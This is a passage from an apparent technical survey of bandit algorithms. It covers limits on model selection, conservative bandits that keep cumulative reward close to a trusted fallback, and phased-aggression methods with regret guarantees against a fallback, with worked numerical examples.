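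If the best learner's regret is of order T^x and x is unknown, a meta-algorithm's regret may grow at a faster rate. In one construction, a learner performs badly for many turns and then finds the best action. A meta-algorithm that limits its losses may never give this learner enough turns to find that action.

### Assumptions that avoid these limits

All of these lower bounds rely on a difference slightly too small to detect in T rounds, so the difference has to shrink as T grows. If every wrong class loses at least a fixed amount Δ per round, regret balancing can eliminate the wrong classes in a limited number of rounds. For linear models, Marinov and Zimmert cite a regret bound of order d√T + d⁴/Δ in this case. With d = 10 features and Δ = 0.2, the second term is 50,000 regardless of T, and the first term overtakes it after 25 million rounds.

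Separation is therefore most useful over long horizons, but the horizon needed can be impractically long. Another method, by Ghosh, Sankararaman and Ramchandran, assumes that every relevant feature has a coefficient of at least γ in absolute value. Its regret is of order √(dT) + D²/γ^4.65, where D is the total number of features and d is the number that matter. For D = 100, d = 10 and γ = 0.1, the second term is about 450 million, and the first term doesn't reach that size until about 2 × 10^16 rounds. In theory, this method removes the extra regret from not knowing the right class, but in this example the guarantee has no practical value.

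Gaps also help when choosing between good learners, because evidence of a fixed difference in reward keeps accumulating. But they don't remove the cost entirely. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) reports a later result by Pacchiano and colleagues that perfect selection among several learners with logarithmic regret is impossible in stochastic problems.

ModCB relies instead on features that vary enough. The exponents in its regret bound, T^(2/3)·d^(1/3), sum to one, a kind of guarantee that Marinov and Zimmert rule out for general policies. It is possible for linear models because ModCB can detect that a larger class would help before it has learned a good model from that class. In the three-action problem, by contrast, detecting that a good policy exists takes about as much data as finding it. A fallback with coverage can also reduce the data needed for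 detection, because it already tries every action.

Knowing the best achievable reward would also help. If the doctor knew from a published trial that the best policy cures 80% of patients, she could reject the age-blind learner once its cure rate had clearly settled at 60%, without testing any age-aware policy. Foster and colleagues note that this kind of test works in general when the learner knows the optimal loss. ModCB estimates a substitute for the optimal loss, but they did not know whether this was possible outside special settings such as linear models.

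### Results from 2026

In 2016, Freund asked for an algorithm whose regret adapts to how much the policies' losses vary, with each policy weighted by the probability that the learner follows it. Foster and colleagues showed that a slightly stronger guarantee would solve their own problem, but Marinov and Zimmert ruled out Freund's version. In *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026) achieve a similar guarantee under full information, but they use different weights, so their result does not contradict the earlier one. They also report that Haipeng Luo has found a separate proof that the guarantee is impossible with the original weights.

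The new weights don't help under bandit feedback. If the learner takes an action with probability p, dividing the action's loss by p gives an estimate whose square can be as large as 1/p². The learner gets this estimate only with probability p, and the original weighting multiplies the square by p again, so its average contribution is at most 1. With a different weight q, the contribution can be as large as q/p. The algorithm of Freund and colleagues can give a policy a positive weight q while never following it, so this ratio has no upper limit.

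Two more papers from 2026 find similar limits for other kinds of unknown structure. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026) considers a learner that doesn't know how many of its actions are optimal. If it knew that 25 out of 100 were, its regret could be about 1.5√T, ignoring logarithms, compared with 9.9√T if only one was. Without that knowledge, no algorithm can come close to the ideal rate for two very different numbers of optimal actions, and finding an algorithm on the Pareto frontier remains an open problem. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) studies rewards that occasionally take extreme values. A learner that doesn't know how common these are can improve its guarantee for milder distributions only by weakening it for more extreme ones.

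## Limiting losses against a trusted fallback action

Lattimore's frontier limits regret to the fallback over a whole run, so a learner can respect it and still treat its first few hundred patients badly. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, impose a limit that holds at every moment. Their example is a company that wants to improve its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue at any point. If the fallback has average reward μ₀, their conservative constraint requires that, after every round t,

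μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t,

where α is the fraction of the fallback's reward that the learner may give up. The constraint concerns average rewards, so an unlucky run of patients on the standard treatment does not violate it.

### The budget

The left side minus the right side is the learner's budget, which must never become negative. Suppose the doctor's standard treatment cures half of her patients and α is 0.1. She then has to average at least 0.45 recoveries per patient, and each choice changes her budget as follows:

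| Treatment | Recovery rate | Change in budget |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| New, useless | 0 | −0.45 |
| New, slightly worse | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| New, better | 0.6 | +0.15 |

Giving nine patients the standard treatment allows one experiment that might produce no recoveries. The nine patients have 4.5 expected recoveries, which is exactly what the constraint requires after ten patients. With α = 0.01, the same experiment would require 99 patients on the standard treatment.

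The doctor doesn't know the recovery rates of the new treatments, so she has to keep a pessimistic account. Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, does this with K new actions and a fallback whose reward is known:

1. For each new action, the learner computes an upper and a lower bound on its average reward. After n trials these lie √(ψ/n) above and below the observed average, where ψ = 2·ln(K·n³/δ) and δ is the error probability. The lower bound is never below zero.
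2. It proposes the action with the highest upper bound, as ordinary UCB would.
3. It computes a pessimistic total. Every past experiment counts at the current lower bound of the action taken, every fallback round counts as μ₀, and the proposal counts at its own lower bound.
4. If the total is at least (1 − α)·μ₀·t, the learner takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the fallback.

The pessimistic total is a safety certificate, a computed lower bound on performance. The learner may leave the fallback only when this bound passes a test. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds are valid at once, and the constraint then holds in every round.

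The account can greatly undervalue new treatments at first. With four new treatments and δ = 0.0001, a treatment that cures 60% of patients needs about 142 trials before its lower bound rises above zero. Until then, each trial counts as a complete failure and requires nine fallback rounds, for a total of about 1,280 fallback rounds. Once the lower bound rises, the learner also revalues the earlier trials, which frees budget for more experiments.

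### What the constraint costs

A simpler method takes the fallback until it has saved enough to cover the worst-case regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm, then runs that algorithm without further checks. The saving phase lasts about √(KT)/(αμ₀) rounds, ignoring logarithms. With four new treatments and a million patients, the doctor would give the standard treatment to the first 40,000, whereas Conservative UCB first tries a new treatment on patient 10.

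The extra regret of Conservative UCB is the number of fallback rounds, N, times Δ₀, the gap between the fallback and the best action. To bound N, Wu and colleagues look at the last round in which the learner took the fallback. The test must have failed in that round. If nᵢ is the number of earlier trials of action i and λᵢ its lower bound, rearranging the failed test gives

α·μ₀·N < (1 − α)·μ₀ + Σ nᵢ·((1 − α)·μ₀ − λᵢ).

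The sum is the shortfall that the experiments appear to have caused. UCB tries an action that is worse than the best by Δᵢ only about L/Δᵢ² times, where L is a logarithmic factor, so such an action's apparent shortfall is at most of order L/Δᵢ. A good action may go on being chosen indefinitely, but its true surplus grows in proportion to nᵢ and the uncertainty about its total only as √nᵢ. Its apparent shortfall therefore peaks and then disappears. Putting the cases together, the extra regret is of order

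(L/(α·μ₀)) · Σ Δ₀/max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ).

No term in the sum exceeds 2, so the extra regret is at most of order KL/(αμ₀), on top of the usual √(KTL). Halving α or the fallback's reward doubles this bound on the extra regret. A small gap between the fallback and the best action shrinks only some of the terms. If the gap is 0.01, a new action that is 0.2 worse than the best adds only 0.05 to the sum. The best action still adds 1, however small the gap, because the learner must play the fallback enough to allow the trials that reveal it. If the fallback is itself the best action, there is no extra regret.

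Some of this cost is unavoidable, as Lattimore's frontier already suggests. A learner that meets the constraint at the end of the run has regret of at most B = αμ₀T to the fallback, and the frontier then implies regret of order KT/B = K/(αμ₀) to some other action. Wu and colleagues prove that this remains true when the learner knows μ₀. For any algorithm that meets the constraint, there is a problem on which its regret is at least the larger of

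K/(51.5·α·μ₀) and √(KT)/7.2.

Conservative UCB is therefore optimal in the worst case up to the logarithmic factor. The proof uses the constraint only in the last round, so enforcing it in every round does not worsen the best achievable order of regret. The first term is larger only when the constraint is very strict. With ten new actions, a million rounds and a fallback reward of 0.5, α would have to be below about 0.0009.

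The upper bound has much larger constants. Wu and colleagues simulated four new actions with average rewards of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, a fallback of 0.5 and α = 0.1. With the ψ given above, their theorem bounds the extra regret over 10,000 rounds by about 23,000, although total regret in this problem cannot exceed 2,000. In the simulations, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB, and having to estimate the fallback's reward made little difference. An algorithm by Lattimore had lower regret but broke the constraint in the early rounds.

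### Why the cost need not grow with time

The factor L contains log T, so the bound of Wu and colleagues on the extra regret rises slowly with the length of the run. A more general version of their argument avoids this. Suppose that after m experiments, the reward a learner can certify is at most c√m below what the best action would have earned, where c covers both regret and the safety margin. Leaving out logarithms and the last proposal, a failed test implies

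α·μ₀·N < c√m − (α·μ₀ + Δ₀)·m.

The right side rises at first, because the learner is still making mistakes, and then falls without limit, because a learner that has found a better action adds to its budget in every round. Its maximum gives

N ≤ c²/(4·α·μ₀·(α·μ₀ + Δ₀)).

When αμ₀ = 0.05 and Δ₀ = 0.1, the learner may need about 33c² fallback rounds, which add about 3.3c² to its regret, whether the run lasts a hundred thousand rounds or a billion. When Δ₀ is 0.01, it may need 83c² fallback rounds, but they add only 0.8c² to the regret because each one loses just 0.01.

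*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) uses this kind of argument for GenCB, a wrapper around any ordinary bandit algorithm. GenCB adds up the rewards the learner has received and counts the next experiment as zero reward. If the total still meets the constraint, the algorithm may choose a new action. The constraint here applies to received rewards and holds with certainty, provided rewards are never negative and the fallback's reward is a known constant. The expected extra regret does not depend on T.

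Counting received rewards also makes the learner less cautious. Du and colleagues ran simulations with 24 to 144 actions, where the fallback had a reward of 0.7 and new actions had rewards between 0.2 and 0.8. GenCB took the fallback less often than Conservative UCB and had significantly lower regret.

The result assumes that some new action is better than the fallback. The wrapped algorithm never proposes the fallback, so if every new action is worse, GenCB uses up its budget as fast as the budget accumulates and can lose up to αμ₀ per round indefinitely. Including the fallback among the wrapped algorithm's actions would solve this.

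### Linear models and checks at intervals

Separate bounds for each action help little when there are thousands of actions or when contexts rarely repeat. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) therefore computes the certificate from a linear model. Its algorithm, CLUCB, maintains a confidence set of coefficient vectors θ and proposes the action that LinUCB would take. It then sums the feature vectors of the proposed action and all past experiments, and finds the lowest reward that any θ in the confidence set predicts for this sum. It takes the proposed action if that prediction, plus the known reward of the fallback rounds, meets the constraint.

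The extra regret again does not grow with T, because the argument above applies with c proportional to the number of features d. The published constants are very large, so with four features, noise of standard deviation 1, αμ₀ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.1, the bound on fallback rounds exceeds 240,000. In a simulation with four features and 100 actions, CLUCB's regret per round approached LinUCB's within 40,000 rounds. LinUCB often broke the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds, and CLUCB never did.

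*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, by Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), attributes most of the remaining extra regret to the pessimistic reward estimates used to check the constraint. They simulated a version of Conservative UCB that uses the true average rewards for this check, and its regret was almost the same as that of unconstrained UCB, so the constraint itself hardly slowed learning in that test.

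CLUCB2 makes two changes to CLUCB. First, it values past experiments by the rewards received, minus a margin for noise, and uses the linear model only for the next action. With d features, the margin after m experiments is of order √m, compared with √(dm) for CLUCB, so it is ten times smaller when d = 100. Second, when LinUCB's first choice fails the test, CLUCB2 looks for the most promising action that passes and takes the fallback only if no such action looks better.

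The tests covered 70 problems, each with ten actions and a million rounds. On the problem where the new algorithm had the smallest advantage, the new bookkeeping alone reduced regret by 43%, the new choice of action alone by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. The proven bound is of the same order as CLUCB's. In a test on joke ratings with α = 0.01, CLUCB2 had less than half the regret of CLUCB.

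Garcelon and colleagues also allow the constraint to be checked only at intervals, as when a manager reviews the figures once a month. The learner can then experiment whenever taking the fallback in all the remaining rounds before the next check would still satisfy the constraint. With α = 0.1, a fallback reward of 0.5 and a check every 100 rounds, it can start with ten experiments in a row even if all of them might yield zero reward, because 90 fallback rounds would still bring the total to the required 45. When the checks are far enough apart, the constraint adds nothing to the regret bound. The interval needed for this grows as d²/(αμ₀)², up to logarithmic factors. If the checks can come at any time without warning, the learner has to meet the constraint in every round.

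### General reward models

Confidence sets are hard to maintain for neural networks and other rich classes. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) instead uses an online regression method whose total squared error exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most Reg(T). The paper works with costs rather than rewards, and requires the learner's total cost to be at most 1 + α times the fallback's. Its algorithm, C-SquareCB, draws a proposal at random, favouring actions with low predicted costs much as FALCON+ favours those with high predicted rewards. To test the proposal, it adds the predicted costs of its past experiments and of the proposal, the known costs of the fallback rounds, and a correction of 16·√(m·(Reg(m) + ln(4/δ))) for prediction error after m experiments.

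Regret is of order √(KT·Reg(T)) plus an extra term of order K·Reg(T)/α when the fallback's cost and its gap to the best action are fixed. For the neural networks that Deb and colleagues analyse, both Reg(T) and the extra term grow as log T. In 5,000-round tests on six classification data sets turned into bandit problems, C-SquareCB and a variant whose bound depends on the best policy's total cost had lower regret than a conservative version of LinUCB.

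Deb and colleagues note that using observed costs in the test would enforce the constraint just as well, but they could not bound the number of fallback rounds with that test. Du and colleagues bounded that number using received rewards, though for problems with one fixed best action. This suggests that the difficulty may lie in the proof rather than the method.

### Learning from comparisons

In a dueling bandit, the learner shows a user two items, such as two answers from a language model, and observes only which one the user prefers. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) assume that each item x has a hidden utility f(x), and that the user prefers x to y with probability σ(f(x) − f(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

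An item's score is defined as its probability of beating the best available item, since no round produces a numerical reward. The best item scores 0.5, and a fallback that loses to it 60% of the time scores 0.4. Under the constraint, the total score of the better item in each displayed pair must be at least (1 − α) times the fallback's total score. With α = 0.1 and this fallback, the requirement is 0.36 per round, and each pair that contains the fallback adds at least 0.04 to the budget.

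#### Why CLUCB's test fails

CLUCB's test requires a lower bound on total utility, which comparisons cannot provide because adding the same amount to every item's utility leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. The paper uses this to build a counterexample in which each round offers two items whose utilities are 0.5 + g·u, with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The fallback is always the worse of the two items, so every possible pair is safe.

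For α = 0.1, g is 0.225. When the confidence set contains the truth, it also contains a model in which utilities are only g·u, because the two models predict the same comparisons. Each experiment therefore counts for at most 0.225 in the test, while the threshold is at least 0.45. A learner that uses this test has to take the fallback in at least 45% of rounds forever. Over a long enough run, its regret is very likely to be at least 0.0014 per round, even if it knows the fallback's utility exactly. The proof covers only CLUCB's unchanged test, and a test that measured other items against the fallback's known utility might avoid the problem.

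MaxInP-BC, the paper's algorithm for linear utilities, builds its certificate from differences in utility. It keeps a set of items that might still be the best and computes a limit c on how far any of them can fall below the best. The better item of any pair from this set scores at least 1/2 − c/4. In the example with a bar of 0.36, playing a pair when c = 1 reduces the certified budget by 0.11, which takes about three fallback rounds to build up, while playing a pair when c = 0.5 adds 0.015.

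#### An informative partner

When the learner is too uncertain to pass the test, MaxInP-BC pairs the fallback item with the promising item whose comparison with the fallback is most uncertain. Any pair that contains the fallback meets the constraint, but if the fallback were shown against itself, the user's choice would be a coin flip and the learner would learn nothing from it.

This comparison is always reasonably informative, because the uncertainty about the difference between two promising items is at most the sum of the uncertainties about how each differs from the fallback. The larger of those two uncertainties is therefore at least half the uncertainty about the learner's preferred pair. Fallback rounds keep reducing c, and the extra regret does not grow with T. How much of this extra regret is unavoidable is an open question.

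Deb and colleagues tested MaxInP-BC with 50 items, ten features and α = 0.05, averaging over 50 simulated problems of 10,000 rounds. The unconstrained version, MaxInP, fell to 84% of the fallback's total score and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC never fell below 99%. It had 1.39 times the regret of MaxInP, while always choosing the fallback had 3.5 times the regret of MaxInP-BC.

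The constraint increased regret more for a second algorithm, which handles general utility functions. With α = 0.02, this algorithm had 2.69 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart, which broke the constraint for about 190 rounds. With α of 0.05 or more, it did at least as well as the counterpart.

Both experiments used grid search to tune the theoretical quantities. For MaxInP-BC, the confidence width was multiplied by 0.05. The theorem does not cover widths this small, so the safety in these tests is an empirical finding. The choice of constraint also matters for users, because the total score can stay the same even when one item in every pair they see is poor.

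### Certificates from a wrong class

These algorithms differ in how much of the safety test depends on the hypothesis class:

| Algorithm | Credit for past experiments | Credit for the next action | Effect of a wrong class on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB | Separate bound for each action | Same | None, as it has no shared model |
| GenCB | Rewards received | Zero | None |
| CLUCB2 | Rewards received, minus a noise margin | Linear model | Overdraft of at most one action's error |
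| CLUCB | Linear model | Linear model | Overdraft can grow without limit |
| C-SquareCB | Predicted costs | Predicted cost | Overdraft can grow without limit |
| MaxInP-BC | Linear utility differences | Same | Overdraft can grow without limit |

Conservative UCB requires only that each action has a fixed average reward and that the noise is limited. It can therefore estimate a treatment's recovery rate from that treatment's past results, even if the treatment works for reasons that no model captures. CLUCB's guarantee requires its confidence set to contain the true coefficients, which do not exist when rewards are not linear.

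CLUCB can then approve harmful actions, as a small example shows. Suppose the model has one feature and no constant term. In odd rounds, a new action has a feature of 1 and gives a reward of 0.8. In even rounds, it has a feature of 0.5 and gives no reward. The fallback has a feature of 0.25 and always gives a reward of 0.5, so the threshold is 0.45 for α = 0.1. If the learner takes the new action equally often in both kinds of round, least squares gives a coefficient of 0.64, which predicts rewards of 0.64 and 0.32. Both are higher than the 0.16 predicted for the fallback, so LinUCB proposes the new action every time.

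The predicted average of 0.48 passes the test, but the true average is 0.40. Once the noise margin is small, CLUCB's certified budget grows by 0.03 per round while the true budget falls by 0.05. After 10,000 such rounds, the learner is 500 below the limit, but the certified budget shows a surplus of about 300.

The errors in this example are large, and smaller ones would use up the budget more slowly or not at all. A constant term would also help, because least squares would then make the predicted total match the observed total almost exactly. But CLUCB does not require a constant term, and a match on past rounds does not show whether the prediction for the next action is accurate.

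CLUCB2 and GenCB would detect the problem because the rewards they receive average only 0.40. CLUCB2 may still overestimate the reward of its next action and exceed the budget, but it counts the loss in the following round, so these excesses cannot accumulate. This correction is impossible when the feedback consists of comparisons, because the learner never observes a score.

Even an accurate account protects the learner only relative to the fallback. In the earlier two-action example, suppose the fallback is action 2, which earns 0.5 per round. A learner that swings between good and bad straight-line fits earns either 0.75 or 0.5 per round, so it always stays above the required 0.45 and the constraint never takes effect. Good periods also allow later bad ones. A thousand rounds at 0.75 build a surplus of 300 over the required 0.45 per round, enough to allow 666 rounds that earn nothing.

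### Widening the bounds

A natural fix is to subtract an allowance b for model error from each experiment's certified reward. If b is at least the average prediction error, the certified total is again below the true total, and the constraint holds with the original probability. The one-feature example requires b = 0.08. For linear models in general, b may need to be of order ε√d because of extrapolation.

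The effect on regret follows from repeating the earlier calculation. The allowance counts twice, because the model may already underestimate a reward by b before the learner subtracts another b. A wrong class also adds some loss g per round to the base learner's own regret. A failed test now implies

α·μ₀·N < c√m − (α·μ₀ + Δ₀ − 2b − g)·m.

If the expression in brackets is positive, the number of fallback rounds is still limited, though the limit is higher. If it is negative, experiments can reduce the certified budget however much the learner has learned, and the fallback rounds may never end. For α = 0.1, a fallback of 0.5, a best action paying 0.6 and g = 0, the worst case looks like this:

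| Allowance b | Certified reward of the best action | Fallback rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | At most 33c² in total |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | At most 100c² in total |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | One per experiment, forever |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | Seven per experiment, forever |
| 0.30 or more | 0 | Nine per experiment, forever |

In the last row, the learner has in effect returned to the fallback permanently. It experiments only in the one round in ten that the budget always allows, so it loses 0.09 per round even if every experiment takes the best action. This change occurs at b = 0.075, which a linear model with 100 features can reach with an error of only 0.0075 per prediction. The learner has to be given a value for b because it cannot measure ε.

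Counting received rewards avoids most of these extra fallback rounds. The allowance then applies only to the next action, so it enters the calculation once instead of m times. With b = 0.1 and a budget that grows by 0.05 in each fallback round, it adds about four fallback rounds over the whole run. Whether the fallback rounds end then depends on whether the learner's actual average reward rises above the bar. A wrong class affects this only through g, the reward actually lost by using it.

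## Protecting the fallback when no model is trusted

If a doctor's fallback treatment would cure half of a million patients, the doctor could satisfy the fractional constraint with α = 0.1 and still cure 50,000 fewer than the fallback. An additive guarantee is much stricter: it keeps expected regret against the fallback constant, or lets it grow only about as fast as log T, while regret against the best fixed action stays close to √T. The algorithms that achieve this use no reward model and work even when an adversary sets the payoffs, so a wrong hypothesis class cannot make them unsafe. But the best fixed action can be a weak benchmark, as in the earlier example where the better drug depends on the patient's age.

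*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) motivates the goal with repeated games such as rock-paper-scissors. A player who sticks to the equilibrium strategy loses nothing on average but may win nothing from a weak opponent. Over T rounds, a standard learning algorithm can win an amount proportional to T from a weak opponent but may lose about √T to a strong one. With an additive guarantee, the player risks only a constant amount and can still exploit weak opponents.

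### Phased aggression

Standard algorithms can do worse than a fallback even when there is nothing to learn. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with full information. Suppose drug A cures every odd-numbered patient and drug B every even-numbered one. Any fixed mixture of the two cures half of all patients. Exponential weights starts with equal probabilities. After A cures the first patient, it shifts them towards A by about 1/√T, where T is the number of patients, but only B can cure the next patient. This happens with every pair, so over 10,000 patients the algorithm loses about 0.01 recoveries per pair, or 50 in total.

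Phased aggression mixes the fallback with a base learner, which starts with a small weight and gets more only when the fallback is clearly doing badly. The fallback can be a single action or any fixed mixture of actions. The method requires an upper bound R on the base learner's regret that holds throughout the run.

1. In phase k, a new copy of the base learner gets weight 2^(k−1)/R, and the fallback gets the rest.
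2. After each round, the algorithm adds up what every action would have earned since the phase began.
3. When the best action leads the fallback by 2R, the phase ends. The algorithm restarts the base learner and doubles its weight.
4. When the weight reaches 1, the base learner acts alone for the rest of the run.

Each phase that ends this way has earned a profit relative to the fallback. The best action is then 2R ahead of the fallback, and the base learner is at most R behind the best action, so it leads the fallback by at least R. Multiplied by its weight, this gives a gain of at least 2^(k−1). If the run stops in the middle of a phase, the base learner may be up to R behind the fallback, which gives a loss of at most 2^(k−1). For R = 16, which suits two drugs and about 740 patients, the ledger looks like this:

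| Phase | Weight on the base learner | Least gain if the phase is completed | Greatest loss if the run ends here | Greatest total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 2 | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4 | 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 8 | 8 | 8 − 7 = 1 |
| 5 | 1 | – | 16 | 16 − 15 = 1 |

Regret to the fallback is therefore at most 1, however long the run. The protection weakens the guarantee against the best action. Each phase adds at most 2R to the regret against that action, so the total is at most 2R(log₂R + 1). For two drugs and a million patients, R is about 589, and the bound is about 12,000.

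Slowing down exponential weights would be much worse. Even-Dar and colleagues consider algorithms whose weights depend only on the difference between two actions' total rewards. For these algorithms, the worst-case regret to the best action times the worst-case regret to the average of the actions is at least of order T, the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, if regret to the average is at most 10 over a million rounds, regret to the best action can reach 100,000. Phased aggression avoids this trade-off by restarting. D-Prod, another algorithm in the same paper, avoids it without restarts. It starts with nearly all its weight on the fallback and updates each action's weight according to how much better that action did than the fallback.

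The extra logarithm cannot be removed entirely. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that any algorithm with regret of order √T to the best action must, on some sequence, also have regret of order √T to the average, even with two actions and full information. Their adversary rewards the trailing action when the learner moves quickly towards the leading one, and rewards the leading action when the learner moves slowly. Even an algorithm allowed regret of up to √(T·log T)/10 to the best action must have regret to the average that grows at least as fast as T^0.02. These results concern only growth rates. For an algorithm with regret of at most √T to the best action, the proven minimum regret to the average after a million rounds is less than a trillionth of a recovery.

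### Why the fallback should try every action

Under bandit feedback, the doctor can't see how much better the best treatment is than the fallback. She has to estimate the difference as EXP4 does, by dividing each observed loss by the probability of choosing that action. These estimates are very noisy if her fallback always gives the standard treatment and the base learner has a tiny weight.

Müller and colleagues solve this problem through coverage, requiring the fallback to take every action with probability at least δ. While the fallback has at least half of the weight, each action has a probability of at least δ/2, so no estimated loss exceeds 2/δ. Because the fallback tries every action, playing it also produces the evidence that may lead the learner to abandon it. With phased aggression and these estimates, expected regret is at most 1 against the fallback and of order √T·log T/δ against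 the best action. The algorithm requires T in advance.

Learning is much slower under bandit feedback than under full information. Suppose drug A cures 10 percentage points more patients than drug B, and the fallback gives A to 10% of patients and B to 90%. The fallback then yields 0.09 fewer recoveries per patient than always giving A. For a million patients, R is about 11,800 instead of 589, so each phase takes about 260,000 patients instead of 13,000. With full information, the base learner would act alone after about 130,000 patients. Under bandit feedback, it has completed only three phases by the end of the run, and its weight is still below 0.1%. The doctor is safe, but she has learned almost nothing she can use, and about 90,000 fewer patients have recovered than if she had always given A.

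Some dependence on δ is unavoidable. Müller and colleagues prove that keeping regret to a fallback with coverage δ constant can force regret of order √(T/δ) to the best action. If the fallback takes an action in 1% of a million rounds, the learner gets about 10,000 observations of it, enough to detect a difference of about 0.01. The learner can miss a slightly smaller improvement, which adds nearly 10,000 to its regret over the run.

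Without coverage, the loss can be far greater. In *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) consider a fallback that always takes one action, and a second action that is either slightly better or slightly worse. They prove that if regret to the fallback is at most of order log T in every such problem, regret to the best action must be of order T/log T in some of them. This fits Lattimore's result for a single protected action.

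Over T = 1 billion rounds, a limit of 21, about log T, allows roughly 9,700 trials of an action that is worse by 0.0022. That is too few to reliably distinguish it from an action that is better by the same amount. Regret to the best action is then provably at least 144,000, while √T is about 32,000.

A doctor who always gives the standard treatment could create coverage by giving each of four new treatments to 1% of her patients. But the guarantee would then protect this mixture rather than the standard treatment. If the standard treatment cures half of the patients and the new ones cure nobody, the mixture cures 48%, which means 20,000 fewer recoveries per million patients. An additive guarantee is therefore most useful when practice already varies, for example because the doctors in a clinic prescribe different drugs.

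The learner can also exclude the actions that the fallback never takes. It then competes only with the best strategy that uses the remaining actions. Müller and colleagues did this for Kuhn poker, a three-card game whose equilibrium strategy never uses some actions. They ran 1,000 rounds against an opponent who always bluffed with a Jack, and repeated the experiment five times. The equilibrium strategy didn't exploit this mistake, and a standard learning algorithm lost money before it began to win. Their algorithm at first did about as well as the equilibrium strategy, then won at nearly the same rate as the standard algorithm, without the early losses.

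### Three algorithms from 2026

Phased aggression needs to know R in advance, and R usually depends on the length of the run. The algorithm is also too cautious when the payoffs are easy to learn, because R reflects the worst case. Three algorithms published in 2026 address different parts of these problems. In the table, Δ is the gap between the best action and the next best, D is the sum of all feedback delays, and the rates omit constants and the number of actions. The stochastic rates assume independent payoffs from a fixed distribution and a unique best action.

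| Algorithm | Feedback | Required coverage | Needs T? | Regret to the fallback | Adversarial regret to the best action | Stochastic regret to the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phased aggression | Full | None | Yes | At most 1 | √T·log T | No separate rate |
| Müller and colleagues | Bandit | Every action | Yes | At most 1 | √T·log T/δ | No separate rate |
| COMPASS-Hedge | Full | None | No | log² T | √T·log² T | log² T/Δ |
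| Prudent-Banker | Bandit, possibly delayed | Every action | Yes | Constant, or log D with delays | √(T/δ) + √(D/δ), times logarithms | No separate rate |
| DUET | Each component used | Every component | No | log T | √(T/δ)·log³ T | log⁴ T/(δΔ) |

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) introduces COMPASS-Hedge, a full-information algorithm that replaces R with a budget that starts small. The algorithm raises the budget only when the base learner's observed regret exceeds it, and then goes back to putting a small weight on the base learner. When the payoffs are easy to learn, the budget stays low and the algorithm can leave a bad fallback much sooner. With a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the stochastic rate is about 1,900 and the adversarial rate is about 191,000, ignoring constants.

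The adversarial rate requires that the learner's past behaviour have only a limited effect on average payoffs. In a test on daily stock returns from 2015 to 2024, COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to its fallback, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. It also had lower regret relative to NVIDIA, the best single stock in hindsight, than standard exponential weights did.

*Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) deals with delayed feedback. If patients take months to recover, the doctor may increase her use of a new treatment before its failures become visible. The algorithm therefore adds a margin to the threshold for ending a phase. If the total delay is D, at most (√(8D + 1) − 1)/2 results can be missing at once, since their delays must add up to at most D. With D = 5,050, that is 100 results. Each could contribute up to 2/δ to the estimates, so for δ = 0.1 the margin is 2,000. D is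 unknown, so the algorithm starts with a low guess and restarts with a higher one when the delays exceed it.

Even without delays, Prudent-Banker improves the dependence on coverage from 1/δ to 1/√δ, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Estimated losses are rarely as large as 2/δ, but the older analysis assumes that every one could be. But the new threshold includes a constant factor of 10, so it is lower than the old one only when δ is below about 0.02.

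In Hu and colleagues' simulations with 100 actions and 50,000 rounds, the algorithm's loss relative to the fallback stayed bounded with and without delays. The fallback took the best fixed action about 90% of the time, so the experiment tested protection more than the ability to improve on a poor fallback.

### DUET's two tests

DUET, from *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, combines an adjustable budget with partial feedback. Each action is a set of components, such as the roads on a route, and the learner sees the loss of every component it uses. This makes coverage easier to achieve. For example, suppose the actions are pairs drawn from three components, and the fallback chooses {1, 2} or {2, 3} with equal probability. It covers all three components, so the learner can estimate the loss of {1, 3} even though the fallback never takes it.

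This assumes that an action's loss is the sum of its components' losses. That is reasonable for travel times, but two drugs may interact, so that their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. DUET doesn't need this assumption if each action is a single component, but the fallback then has to try every action.

DUET keeps a budget B for the base learner's regret. If L is the largest possible loss in a round, B starts at 2L and the base learner's weight at 1/2. In each phase, the algorithm uses estimated losses to track two quantities:

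- U is how far the base learner is behind the best fixed action, or zero if it is ahead.
- G is how far the fallback is behind that same action.

After every round, it runs two tests in this order:

1. If U is greater than B, the base learner has exceeded its budget. DUET doubles B, resets the weight to L/B and restarts the base learner.
2. Otherwise, if G is greater than 4B and the weight is below 1, the fallback has done badly while the base learner has stayed within its budget. DUET doubles the weight and restarts the base learner.

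If neither test applies, the phase continues. With L = 1, the first budget is 2. If U exceeds 2, the budget rises to 4 and the weight falls to 1/4. The base learner can therefore lose influence again, unlike in phased aggression.

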